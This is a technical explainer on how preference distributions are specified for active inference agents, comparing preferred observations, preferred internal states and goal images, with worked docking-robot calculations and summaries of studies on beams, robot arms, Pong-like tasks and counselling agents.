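# How to give an active inference agent its preferences: observations, internal states, rewards and learned preferences compared

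## What an active inference agent is and where its preferences enter

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by minimising free energy, which measures how poorly its probabilistic model of the world accounts for what the agent senses. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, eye movements, hallucinations and social conformity among the framework's applications. Engineers have since used active inference to build robot controllers and game-playing programs.

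An active inference agent has a preference distribution instead of a built-in reward. This is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent acts to bring about the outcomes to which it assigns high probability. The distribution thus expresses a wish in the form of an expectation. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards, where "believes" refers to a probability distribution rather than a conscious opinion. Someone has to decide what the distribution covers and which probabilities it contains, and what this decision involves depends on how the rest of the agent works.

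### The model and its tables

The agent cannot see the actual state of the environment, called the environment state. It receives observations that depend on this state, and its actions change the state. The agent uses its observations to choose actions through a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states change under actions and produce observations.

One example is a robot that should dock at its charger. It is either docked or undocked, but it can't observe which directly. Its only sensor detects whether a light on the charger is green or red. The light is green with probability 0.9 when the robot is docked and 0.2 when it is undocked. These numbers make up the likelihood, the part of the model that gives the probability of each observation in each internal state. A transition table gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.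 A policy is a sequence of actions, and the robot considers two policies of one action each. "Go" ends with the robot docked with probability 0.8, and "stay" with probability 0.1. These two figures summarize a full transition table by averaging over the robot's beliefs about whether it starts docked.

For a longer run of time steps, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write the model as a product of an initial belief and the entries of the two tables:

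p(o, s | a) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × ∏ p(oₜ | sₜ)

Here o stands for observations, s for internal states and a for actions. The environment has its own rules for moving between states and emitting observations, and these may differ from the agent's tables. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) call the environment the "generative process" and the agent's approximation of it the "generative model".

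An internal state is a value of a variable in the agent's model, and it represents some condition of the world. The robot's battery charge and motor temperature are not internal states in this sense. They count as part of the environment, because the robot learns of them only through sensors. Van Oostrum and colleagues use the term this way and note that a model usually has far fewer internal states than the environment has real ones. According to Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, the two sets need not correspond, so long as the internal states account for the observations. Da Costa and colleagues, who start from the physics of living systems, use "internal states" for the inside of the organism itself, which encodes its beliefs, and "hidden states" for the variables in the model. The docking robot is an easy case because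 its model has exactly the two states that matter in the world.

Tables of this kind stop being practical once the sensor is a camera. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, too many to list with their probabilities. Neural networks then replace the tables. In the usual arrangement, as Mazzaglia and colleagues describe it, an encoder infers an internal state (called a latent state when a network has learned it) from the image, a second network predicts the next latent state, and a decoder generates an image from it. The decoder commonly treats every pixel as an independent Gaussian with a fixed spread, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the squared error summed over pixels. A small feature adds little to that sum, even if it is important. The charger's light might occupy only a dozen pixels, and a network could reproduce the wall behind it accurately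 while losing the colour of the light. The model would then contain nothing that a preference about that colour could refer to.

### Perception as free energy minimisation

Perception consists in finding a belief q(s) about the internal state that fits the latest observation. The agent picks the belief with the lowest variational free energy:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − E( ln p(o | s) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. E is the average under the belief q. The literature calls the divergence "complexity" and the average "accuracy". A good belief makes the observation likely while differing as little as possible from what the model predicted beforehand.

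Suppose the robot has executed "go" and the light turns green. Before the observation, the probability of being docked was 0.8 under the model. If the robot keeps that belief, complexity is zero and F is 0.406 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Bayes' rule raises the probability of docked to 0.72/0.76, or 0.947, which lowers F to 0.274. This is the minimum, because F cannot be lower than the surprise of the observation, which is its negative log probability under the model, −ln 0.76 = 0.274. With two states, Bayes' rule gives the answer directly. Minimising F is useful when the sum over states is too large to compute, as it is with images.

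A low free energy here means that the model has explained the light, whether or not the outcome is good. A robot that stays put and sees red has a surprise of −ln 0.73, or 0.315, hardly more than the robot that docks and sees green, because red was likely under the model after "stay". *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the belief produced by this minimisation identifies the most likely state of the environment but leaves open which action to select.

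### Scoring a policy by expected free energy

To compare policies the agent needs a score for observations that it has not yet received. That score is the expected free energy G, lower being better, and it is here that the preference distribution, written C(o), enters the calculation:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + E( H( p(o | s) ) )

Here π is a policy, and q(o | π) is the predicted distribution of observations under that policy. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, which is zero for a certain outcome and 0.693 nats for a fair coin toss. The divergence in this formula is the risk, which measures how far the outcomes predicted under the policy are from the preferred outcomes specified by C. Torresan and colleagues describe it as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent, although "how things are" refers to a prediction, which can be wrong. The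 remaining term is the ambiguity, the expected uncertainty about observations given the states the policy leads to.

Most of this can be calculated for the robot before anyone chooses a preference. The chance of green is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 under "go" and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 under "stay". The light's entropy is 0.325 nats when the robot is docked and 0.500 when it is not, so the ambiguity of "go" is 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.500 = 0.360, and that of "stay" is 0.483.

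| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of being docked | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Predicted chance of a green light | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Entropy of the predicted light (nats) | 0.551 | 0.583 |
| Ambiguity (nats) | 0.360 | 0.483 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.191 | 0.100 |

The bottom row belongs to another way of writing the same score. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the two versions equal:

G(π) = − information gain − E( ln C(o) )

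Information gain is how far an observation will shift the agent's belief about the state on average, measured as a divergence. After "go", a green light would move the probability of docked from 0.8 to 0.947, and a red light would move it to 0.333. The average of the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each light, is 0.191 nats. The other term is the expected log preference, which is high when the policy leads mostly to outcomes that have a high probability under C.

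To get from one version to the other, one splits the risk in two:

risk = E( −ln C(o) ) − H( q(o | π) )

Risk is thus the expected negative log preference minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Information gain is that entropy minus ambiguity (0.551 − 0.360 = 0.191 for "go"), so the two formulas for G are equal.

Because risk is expected negative log preference minus the entropy of the outcomes, an agent can prefer a less reliable action. Suppose a designer sets the preference for green at exactly 0.76, and the robot also has a flawless manoeuvre that docks every time and so yields a green light with probability 0.9. The flawless manoeuvre has the lower expected negative log preference, 0.390 against 0.551 for "go". But its outcomes are also less varied, with an entropy of 0.325 against 0.551, so its risk is 0.065 while that of "go" is zero. Adding the ambiguities (0.325 and 0.360)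 gives totals of 0.390 for the flawless manoeuvre and 0.360 for "go", so the robot rates the fallible "go" higher. An agent that minimises risk tries to match the whole preference distribution, including its spread, so it matters whether a designer gives it soft preferences, spread over several outcomes, or hard ones, concentrated on a single outcome.

The score has two common variations. In the first, an agent that is still learning its tables also values what a policy would teach it about them. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, include this as a novelty term, which they subtract from risk and ambiguity. The term is zero for the docking robot, which knows its tables. In the second, the preference distribution covers internal states instead of observations, and risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred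 states. Da Costa and colleagues show that the risk over states equals the risk over observations plus a further divergence, so the two are close only when that divergence is small. Champion and colleagues add that if all the versions of G are to follow from a single definition, a given likelihood is compatible with only some preferences over observations.

### From scores to actions

The agent turns its scores into a choice with the softmax function, which assigns every policy a probability that falls as its expected free energy rises:

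P(π) = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) )

The sum runs over all the policies the agent considers. γ is a precision, or inverse temperature. When it is high, the agent almost always takes the policy with the lowest G, and when it is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random. Some versions add a term for habit, or for how well a policy fits the observations so far. Van Oostrum and colleagues leave both out of their main account, the habit term for simplicity and the fit term because it matters only in specific cases.

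Implementations use the resulting probabilities differently. Van Oostrum and colleagues sample a policy, execute its next action, and plan again at the following step. Torresan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action and take the action with the largest total. When two policies have close scores, the sampling agent will quite often act on the worse one, while the other agent never will. The number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so larger problems need some form of search.

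Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a standard test case, a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm it is in. The agent starts in the centre without knowing where the reward is. Its preference distribution is mild, weighting reward, no reward and loss in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. In their table of two-step policies, those that begin by visiting the cue have a combined probability of about 30 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for each arm, so the cue is the most likely first destination by a small margin. Once the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn, so the information gain drops to zero and only the preferences make it favour the arm with the reward.

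### Why somebody has to supply the preferences

None of this machinery generates a goal, so the robot has none if C is flat, with green and red at 0.5 each. The expected negative log preference is then 0.693 for both policies, and they differ only in information gain, as Da Costa and colleagues note for the general case. G is 0.502 for "go" and 0.593 for "stay", so the robot goes with probability 0.52 at a precision of 1 and 0.71 at a precision of 10. It is more likely to go to the charger because the light is more informative there, and it would be more likely to stay if the light were more informative away from the charger.

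Nuijten and colleagues recently showed that an agent can plan by minimising a variational free energy, the same kind of quantity that governs perception, with no separate planning procedure. The designer still has to specify the agent's preferences, because their scheme multiplies the generative model by additional factors, one of which is a prior over the future states that the agent should reach.

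Many papers obscure this point by writing P(o) both for the preferences and for the probability of an observation under the agent's own model. Champion and colleagues warn that these are different objects, because the model's forecast changes as observations come in, whereas the preferences usually stay fixed throughout a run. If the robot is equally likely to go or to stay, its model forecasts green with probability 0.515, whether or not anyone wants the robot charged. Champion and colleagues avoid the confusion by keeping separate forecast and target distributions from the start.

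Da Costa and colleagues suppose that an organism is born with certain preferences that experience cannot change, such as a body temperature near 37°C. A robot inherits no such preferences, and Mazzaglia and colleagues acknowledge that defining the right ones for an artificial agent can be problematic. Torresan and colleagues hold that the preference distribution generally has to be fixed in advance, because active inference agents usually cannot learn what they should do. They add that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify it.

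Mazzaglia and colleagues sort the methods for setting an agent's preferences into four kinds. First, the designer can specify preferred observations, for example by assigning a high probability to the robot seeing the green light. A sensor reading taken in the right situation is enough to define the target. Second, the designer can specify preferred internal states, such as "docked", which requires either knowing the model's states or having a way to infer the preferred state from a preferred observation. Third, if a reward function already exists, as in the standard test environments of reinforcement learning, the designer can convert it into preferences by assigning higher probability to outcomes with more reward. Fourth, the agent can learn its preferences from its own earlier experience or from an expert's demonstrations, though the designer still has to decide which experience or which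 expert to use.

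## Specifying preferred observations

Specifying preferred observations is easy when a sensor has only a few possible readings. It is much harder with a camera, because a picture of the goal makes a poor target, even though it seems the natural choice.

### Filling in a preference table

The designer starts by listing the agent's observation channels, which are the separate streams of readings it receives, together with the values each channel can take. The docking robot has one channel, the charger's light, with the values green and red. The designer then gives every value a log-preference c(o), a number that is higher for better outcomes. Only the differences between these numbers matter, so the worst value can simply get zero. Finally, the softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities:

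C(o) = exp( c(o) ) / Σ exp( c(o′) )

The sum runs over all the values of the channel. If red gets 0 and green gets 2.944, the preference is 0.05 for red and 0.95 for green, because exp(2.944) is 19 and 19/20 is 0.95. The negative log preference is then 0.051 nats for green and 2.996 for red. The risk is the average of these two values, weighted by the predicted chance of each light (0.76 for green after "go", 0.27 after "stay"), minus the entropy of the light.

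| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (nats) | 0.207 | 1.617 |
| Ambiguity (nats) | 0.360 | 0.483 |
| Expected free energy (nats) | 0.567 | 2.100 |

At a precision of 1, the robot now goes to the charger with probability 0.82, up from 0.52 with no preference. Most of the gap between the two policies comes from the risk. The preference concerns only the reading, so a green light satisfies it even if the robot has interfered with its own sensor.

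An agent with several observation channels needs a preference table for each, and the log-preferences are added across channels. If a channel is irrelevant to the goal, the designer gives all its values the same preference. Suppose the robot also has a microphone that sorts sound into four levels. A preference of 0.25 for each level adds ln 4, or 1.386 nats, to the expected negative log preference of every policy, so it cannot favor one policy over another. The microphone can still affect the choice through information gain. If the charger hums, the sound helps the robot infer whether it is docked, so policies that bring the robot within earshot score better.

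### Preference tables for a beam and a frame

In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026) used such tables to control two simulated structures. In the first, the agent places a 1 kg load at one of ten positions along a metre-long aluminium beam and tries to bend the beam as much as possible. The best position depends on whether clamps hold the beam at its left end, its right end or both. The clamping changes at random, and the agent must infer it from three noisy sensors.

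The agent receives two channels, both computed from the same sensor readings. For the first, a reservoir (a fixed network of 400 randomly connected artificial neurons) transforms the readings, and a clustering algorithm sorts the results into a few categories. These categories help the agent infer the clamping, and it has no preference among them. The second channel is the average squared size of the readings, divided into six levels. The preference for bending is defined over these levels, with log-preferences that rise from 0 to 5 in equal steps. After normalisation, the top level has a probability of 0.634 and the bottom level 0.004.

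The second structure is a frame of two columns and a crossbeam. Oscillating loads shake it from changing directions. The agent chooses one of five stiffness levels for the columns and one of five for the crossbeam, and should suppress vibration while using as little stiffness as possible. It therefore has preferences on three channels, one for vibration and one for each stiffness setting.

| Level | Bending of the beam | Vibration of the frame | Stiffness (columns or crossbeam) |
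|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.46 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 3 | −4.17 | −1.93 |
| 5 | 4 | −6.06 | −2.30 |
| 6 | 5 | −8.10 | (no such level) |

The vibration column follows the formula −(i − 1)^1.3 and the stiffness column −(j − 1)^0.6, where i and j are the levels. Torzoni and colleagues put no further weights on the channels, so these numbers alone determine how much vibration the agent accepts to keep stiffness low. Raising stiffness from the lowest level to the highest lowers the total preference value by 2.30. Leaving information gain aside, this is worthwhile if vibration falls from level 3 to level 1, a gain of 2.46, but not if it falls only from level 2 to level 1, a gain of 1. A designer who picks numbers for each channel separately can easily set such a trade-off without noticing.

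Over 100 runs with the beam, the agent's final score was about 15 per cent higher than that of a version that learned and pursued the same preferences but did not seek information. Over 50 runs with the frame, it was the most efficient of the four agents compared. It stiffened the columns against sideways loads and the crossbeam against vertical ones, which makes mechanical sense. Torzoni and colleagues compared the agent only with reduced versions of itself, in simulation, so their results are good evidence that seeking information helps but don't show whether a preference table works better than another way of stating the objective.

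The study also shows a practical advantage of specifying preferences over observations. The agent's internal states for the clamping had no meaning at the start, because it had not yet learned which readings went with each one. Nobody could have written a preference over those states in advance, but the level of bending had a meaning from the first step.

That meaning was relative, however, because the levels were scaled to the range of readings within each category during the agent's first 1,000 random trial moves. Level 6 means "large for this category of response", and the same level can stand for different amounts of bending under different clamping. Torzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not invariant and that comparisons with other methods would need a more objective one.

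### Why a goal image makes a poor target

There are too many possible images to list a preference for each in a table, so the designer needs a formula that assigns a preference to any image. The simplest approach is to photograph the goal and have the agent prefer images close to the photograph. Mazzaglia and colleagues noted in their 2022 survey that active inference implementations had rarely used such preferences, because high-dimensional observations are hard to match.

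Suppose an overhead camera watches the docking robot and produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The robot appears as a white square of 5 by 5 pixels on a black floor. The designer docks it by hand, takes a picture, and centres a Gaussian with a variance of 1 on the value of each pixel. The negative log preference for an image x, given the goal image g, is then half the sum of the squared differences, plus a constant that is the same for every image:

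−ln C(x) = ½ Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ)² + constant

If the robot is somewhere else on the floor, 25 pixels are black that should be white, and 25 are white that should be black. Each of these 50 pixels has a squared difference of 1, and half their sum is 25 nats. If the robot is docked correctly but the room is lighter, so that each pixel is 0.15 brighter, each of the 4,096 squared differences is only 0.0225, but half their sum is about 46 nats.

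| Image compared with the goal image | Cost (nats above a perfect match) |
|---|---|
| Robot docked, same light | 0 |
| Robot 1 pixel to the side of the dock | 5 |
| Robot 4 pixels to the side | 20 |
| Robot 5 or more pixels to the side | 25 |
| Robot outside the picture | 12.5 |
| Robot docked, every pixel 0.15 brighter | about 46 |

The correct scene in new light therefore scores worse than a wrong scene in the old light. A brightness shift of 0.11 would cancel the whole benefit of docking. Widening the Gaussian doesn't help, because a larger variance divides all the penalties by the same number without changing their order. A Laplace distribution, which sums absolute rather than squared differences, makes the problem worse. With a scale of 1, the penalty is 50 nats for the misplaced robot and 614 nats for the change of light.

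The costs also do little to guide the robot towards the charger. The cost stays at 25 until the white square begins to overlap its target, so the robot can cross most of the floor without changing it. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would find all its policies equally good. Worse, the robot can halve the cost by driving out of the picture, since that removes the 25 misplaced white pixels. If docking is beyond its planning horizon and the policies are otherwise equal, a robot with a precision of 1 would be about 270,000 times more likely to leave the picture than to wait on the floor.

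Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, observed the same flatness when the task was to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm into a small sphere. The goal was an image of the arm in the right position. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that compared pixels valued the goal at 1.00 and a completely different pose at 0.98, because most of the image was background either way. They also point out that distance in pixels can differ greatly from distance in actions. If the goal is behind a door, the view of the closed door looks nothing like the goal, although the agent only has to open the door.

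A designer could give the important pixels a narrow spread and the rest a wide one, but this requires knowing where in the image the important things will appear. The designer could also encode the goal image into a latent state, but the preference would then be over internal states. To keep the preference on observations, the designer could replace the pixel comparison with a learned measure of similarity or apply the preference to a single quantity extracted from the image.

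### Replacing pixels with a learned similarity

The agent in *Contrastive Active Inference* learns a similarity between images and latent states instead of generating images with a decoder. Its critic, a pair of neural networks, scores how well an image o matches a latent state s. One network maps the image to a vector h(o), the other maps the latent state to a vector g(s) of the same length, and the score f(o, s) is their dot product.

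During training, the agent encodes an image into a latent state and compares the critic's score for this true pair with its scores for K other images:

contrastive score = f(o, s) − ln( (1/K) Σ exp f(oⱼ, s) )

Training increases this number, so the critic has to learn what distinguishes the matching image from the others. In the arm task, 29 of the comparison images came from the same episode as the matching image and 870 came from other episodes. If the lighting stays constant during an episode, the critic can't use it to tell the matching image from those 29, so it has to rely on something that changes from moment to moment, such as the arm's pose.

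This procedure still counts as minimising free energy. The accuracy term, which contains ln p(o | s), becomes the mutual information between images and latent states when we subtract ln p(o), which does not depend on the model. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The average contrastive score is a lower bound on it, so Mazzaglia and colleagues replace the accuracy term with that score and leave the complexity term unchanged.

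To choose actions, the agent predicts future latent states and computes the same score with the goal image in place of o. A predicted state scores well if it matches the goal image better than it matches other images. For example, if the critic gives the goal image 4 and every comparison image 0, the contrastive score is 4. If it gives all of them 4, the contrastive score is 0, because the state matches every image equally well. The objective also favors varied actions. It no longer has an explicit information gain term, although Mazzaglia and colleagues argue that the comparison with other images has an effect similar to reducing ambiguity.

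They compared four agents with similar networks. Two were active inference agents that saw a goal image but never a reward, one using the contrastive score and the other comparing pixels. The other two were reinforcement learning agents that received the reward: Dreamer, then a leading method that plans with a learned model, and a contrastive version of Dreamer. All four saw 64-by-64-pixel images and were judged by the rewards they collected.

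In the first two tasks, the agent had to cross an empty grid to a green square. On the 6 by 6 grid, the contrastive agent did about as well as the two agents with rewards. On the 8 by 8 grid, it reached the goal twice as consistently as the pixel-comparing agent, whose average reward mostly stayed below 0.4 out of 1. In the arm task, with either a large or a small sphere, the contrastive agent was the first to reach stable high rewards, and the pixel-comparing agent failed in every run.

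A harder version of the arm task varied the colours and the camera angle and played videos in the background. The goal image kept the original plain blue background, so it never matched what the agent saw. The contrastive agent still succeeded, but Dreamer failed despite having the reward, because its model reproduced details of the background and not the pose of the arm. This is direct evidence that a learned similarity can work under visual changes that make a pixel comparison fail, at least for an arm with a fixed target position.

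The method also needed less computation. The critic used 15.4 million multiply-and-add operations, compared with 212.2 million for the decoder, and training took 0.84 times as long as Dreamer's. The pixel-comparing agent took 3.24 times as long as Dreamer because it had to generate images during planning too. These comparisons date from 2021 and are weak evidence of how the method would fare against current reinforcement learning.

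The designer needs a picture of the goal, and training data in which the agent has encountered the goal or something close to it. Mazzaglia and colleagues warn that an agent that has never seen the desired outcome may settle for the most similar state it knows. Their grid task shows how this could happen: the critic gave high values to all four corners of the grid, though only one contained the green square. The critic may also miss a difference that matters to the designer. If the charger's light was always green when the robot docked during training, the critic had little basis for distinguishing a docked robot with a red light from one with a green light.

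Researchers have since applied preferences over complex observations to conversation. In *Know You Before You Speak*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a counselling agent called PUMA that chooses its next move by expected free energy, with a preference over what the client will say next. Possible sentences, like possible images, cannot all be listed, and fixed modules built on a language model carry out the inference. With the small language model Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 75.9 per cent of simulated clients to the stage of preparing for a change in behaviour, compared with 52.0 per cent for the best of five other counselling agents. Without selection by expected free energy, PUMA's figure fell to 62.1 per cent. Because this change removed both the preference and the drive to reduce uncertainty, the result does not show how much the preference contributed.

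### Preferring one extracted quantity

An agent can receive images without having a preference about them. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) released a test environment that works this way. It resembles the video game Pong. A ball falls from the top of the screen, and the agent moves a bat along the bottom to catch it. Four numbers describe what the agent needs to observe: the ball's height, its sideways position, the bat's position, and a collision signal between 0 and 1. The agent has a Gaussian preference centred on a collision signal of 1 and no preference about the other three numbers.

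The collision signal varies smoothly with the distance between ball and bat, so it avoids the flatness of a goal image. On a screen 2 units wide, when the ball is level with the bat, the formula gives 0.44 for a perfect catch, 0.31 for a sideways miss of 0.1, and 0.10 for a miss of 0.3. A plan that brings the bat closer therefore scores better even if it still misses. The signal cannot reach the preferred value of 1, but this does no harm because the Gaussian still ranks 0.44 above every lower value. A trial counts as a catch when the signal exceeds 0.4.

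Kaul and colleagues tested two active inference agents. The state agent receives the four numbers directly, with some noise. The pixel agent receives a greyscale image, and a small neural network estimates the four numbers from it. At every step, both agents generate a few hundred random plans, simulate each one, and take the first action of the best plan. In the main experiments they rank plans by the preference alone, without information gain, because they already have an accurate model of how the ball and bat move. A baseline agent without active inference calculates where the ball will land and steers the bat there.

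In the easiest of the environment's three scenarios, the ball falls straight down at a constant speed. In the second, it falls straight down at an unknown speed, and in the hardest, it falls at an angle of 35 degrees at an unknown speed. Each scenario has eight noise conditions. For the state agent, these range from almost clean readings to large errors in the readings and in its starting beliefs about the ball. For the pixel agent, the images are either clean or have random grain, blur, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

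According to Kaul and colleagues, the baseline's catch rate falls in the harder scenarios when uncertainty is high, while the state agent still catches the ball reliably as long as it considers enough plans and looks far enough ahead. Shorter planning horizons lowered the state agent's catch rate, most of all in the hardest scenario. The form of the preference helps to explain why. While the ball is high above the bat, the collision signal is close to zero whatever the bat does, so the agent has almost no basis for choosing between plans that end before the ball arrives.

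The pixel agent's catch rates varied widely. Each figure below comes from 30 trials with 300 plans of 100 steps, so differences of less than about 0.2 could be due to chance.

| Scenario and image size | Clean images | Strong grain | Strong salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, 16 × 16 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Easiest, 32 × 32 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Easiest, 64 × 64 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
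| Hardest, 16 × 16 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Hardest, 32 × 32 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Hardest, 64 × 64 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The preference was the same in every cell, so the losses come from the network that reads the images. Kaul and colleagues had trained it on 30,000 examples with only slight noise, to test how well it handled noise it had not been trained on. It performed badly, and larger images made its performance worse. At 64 by 64 pixels it struggled in the hardest scenario even without noise. Extracting a channel solves the problem of stating the preference, but the extractor's accuracy limits how well the agent can pursue it.

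This remedy requires more knowledge from the designer than a goal image does. Kaul and colleagues had to know that contact between ball and bat was what mattered, write a formula for it, and train the network on images for which they knew the true positions. A simulator provides those positions automatically, but for a real robot somebody has to label images or install another sensor.

For the docking robot, the extracted quantity could be the colour of the charger's light. A detector trained on labelled pictures would report green or red, and the designer could return to the preference table that gives green 0.95. Suppose the detector misreads one picture in ten, whichever colour the light is. The chance of a green report is then 0.82 when the robot is docked and 0.26 when it is not, instead of 0.9 and 0.2. If the robot's likelihood table contains these corrected figures, the expected free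 energy is 0.799 for "go" and 2.004 for "stay". The robot still favours docking, by 1.21 nats instead of 1.53. If the table still has the old figures, the robot will plan as though the detector made no mistakes and give too much weight to every wrong report.

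## Specifying preferred internal states

The designer of the docking robot cares about the green light only as a sign that the robot has docked. A preference over internal states skips the sign and names the condition. C(s) assigns a probability to every state in the agent's model, and the risk compares these preferred states with the states that the agent predicts under a policy:

G(π) = KL( q(s | π) ‖ C(s) ) + E( H( p(o | s) ) )

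The ambiguity term is unchanged. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering treatment of the framework, uses this form of the score. Specifying C(s) is the hard part, because a state has meaning only within a particular model.

### Naming, sensing or encoding the preferred state

If the designer built the model by hand, its states have names and the preference is a short table. For example, a robot's table might assign probability 0.95 to "docked" and 0.05 to "undocked".

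| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states (nats) | 0.140 | 2.376 |
| Ambiguity (nats) | 0.360 | 0.483 |
| Expected free energy (nats) | 0.500 | 2.859 |

At a precision of 1, the robot goes to the charger with probability 0.91, compared with 0.82 when the 0.95 preference applied to the green light. The probability of a green light differs less between the two policies than the probability of being docked does. After "stay", the light is green 27 per cent of the time, although the robot has only a 10 per cent chance of being docked.

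Torresan and colleagues use this procedure in their grid world, where each state is a square. A preferred state can also enter the calculation outside the risk term. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding of abstract structure* (2026) steers its agent towards preferred states by adding a separate prior over policies to the expected free energy.

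A designer without a state model can treat the sensor readings as the states, as reinforcement learning often does. The robot's states are then "green" and "red", and each state produces its own reading with certainty, so the ambiguity is zero. With a 0.95 preference for green, the expected free energy equals the risk calculated earlier for the light, which is 0.207 for "go" and 1.617 for "stay". This is harmless if the readings contain all the information the agent needs, as joint angles might for a slow robot arm. But the docking robot can no longer represent the possibility that the light is misleading, so it has no reason to look for better evidence.

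For an agent that observes through a camera, the designer usually feeds a goal observation to the agent's encoder, or inference network, and stores the resulting distribution over states as C(s). *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes a common variant in which the designer sets a preference over observations and extends it to states using the agent's recognition density, its learned mapping from observations to probable states.

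The docking robot can do this with Bayes' rule instead of a network. If the designer shows it a green light when it considers both states equally likely, its belief in "docked" is 0.45/0.55, or 0.818, and this becomes the preference. If the designer shows it the green light just after "go", the result is 0.947. Just after "stay" it is only 0.333, so the stored goal would favour being undocked. With encoders that carry a memory of earlier states and actions, the stored goal also depends on what came before, so a designer should encode the goal at the end of a run that reaches it.

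### How state and observation preferences constrain each other

A preference over states implies one over observations, provided the agent wants each state to come with the observations it usually produces. For the robot, the implied preference for green is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. If the robot put all its preference on being docked, the implied preference for green would be 0.9, because the light at the charger is red a tenth of the time. If it put all its preference on being undocked, the implied preference would be 0.2.

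Therefore, no probability distribution over the states produces the 0.95 preference for green. Solving 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.95 gives x = 1.07 for "docked" and 1 − x = −0.07 for "undocked", which are not valid probabilities.

Champion and colleagues, whose analysis appeared in *Neural Computation* in February 2026, derive the general rule for discrete states and observations one step ahead. If A is the likelihood table, with a column for every state, the two preferences must satisfy

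C(o) = A × C(s)

The valid preferences over observations are thus weighted averages of the columns of A. In their example, the likelihood of one observation is 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, and the designer wants that observation with probability 0.8. Solving the equation gives state preferences of 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. Rescaling them would not solve the equation, because A is invertible and so there is no other solution. Only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 are valid here, and noisier sensors would narrow that range.

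The rule assumes that the target distribution uses the same likelihood as the generative model, which Champion and colleagues call the likelihood constraint. The restriction disappears if every state produces a single observation that no other state produces, which makes A a permutation matrix. It also doesn't apply to an agent that has a preference table for observations and no preference over states. The robot with the 0.95 preference for green plans well, even though that preference can't be expressed as a preference over its two states.

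Agents that have preferences over both states and observations need more care. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) each attach one preference to states and another to observations. When both preferences multiply the model as factors, any numbers are mathematically allowed, but the combination may not mean what the designer intended. Suppose the designer gives the robot a preference of 0.95 for "docked" and 0.95 for green. Multiplying the likelihood table by both preferences and normalising, with the two states equally likely beforehand, gives a target in which the robot is docked with probability 0.986 and sees green with probability 0.992, instead of 0.95 for each. In this target, a docked robot sees green with probability 0.994, although the real probability is only 0.9.

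### Why the two risks differ

Even when the preferences are compatible, the risk over states and the risk over observations usually differ by the extra divergence that Da Costa and colleagues identified. Under the likelihood constraint, the relation is

risk over states = risk over observations + E( KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o) ) )

The last term measures the divergence between two beliefs about the state after an observation. The agent would reach the first under the policy, and the second if its preferences described the world correctly. A divergence is never negative, so the risk over states is an upper bound on the risk over the implied observations.

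| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states, docked preferred at 0.95 (nats) | 0.140 | 2.376 |
| Risk over observations, green preferred at 0.865 (nats) | 0.040 | 0.918 |
| Difference (nats) | 0.100 | 1.458 |

For "go", a green light would leave the robot 94.7 per cent sure that it had docked, against 98.8 per cent under the preferences. After a red light the figures would be 33.3 and 70.4 per cent. The divergences are 0.040 and 0.292 nats, and their average, weighted by the chance of each light, is the 0.100 in the table.

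A broken light makes the difference extreme. If it were green half the time whatever the robot did, the implied preference for green would be 0.5, every policy would match it exactly, and the risk over observations would be zero. The risk over states would still be 0.140 for "go" and 2.376 for "stay". The robot would head for the charger based only on its transition table and could not check whether it had arrived.

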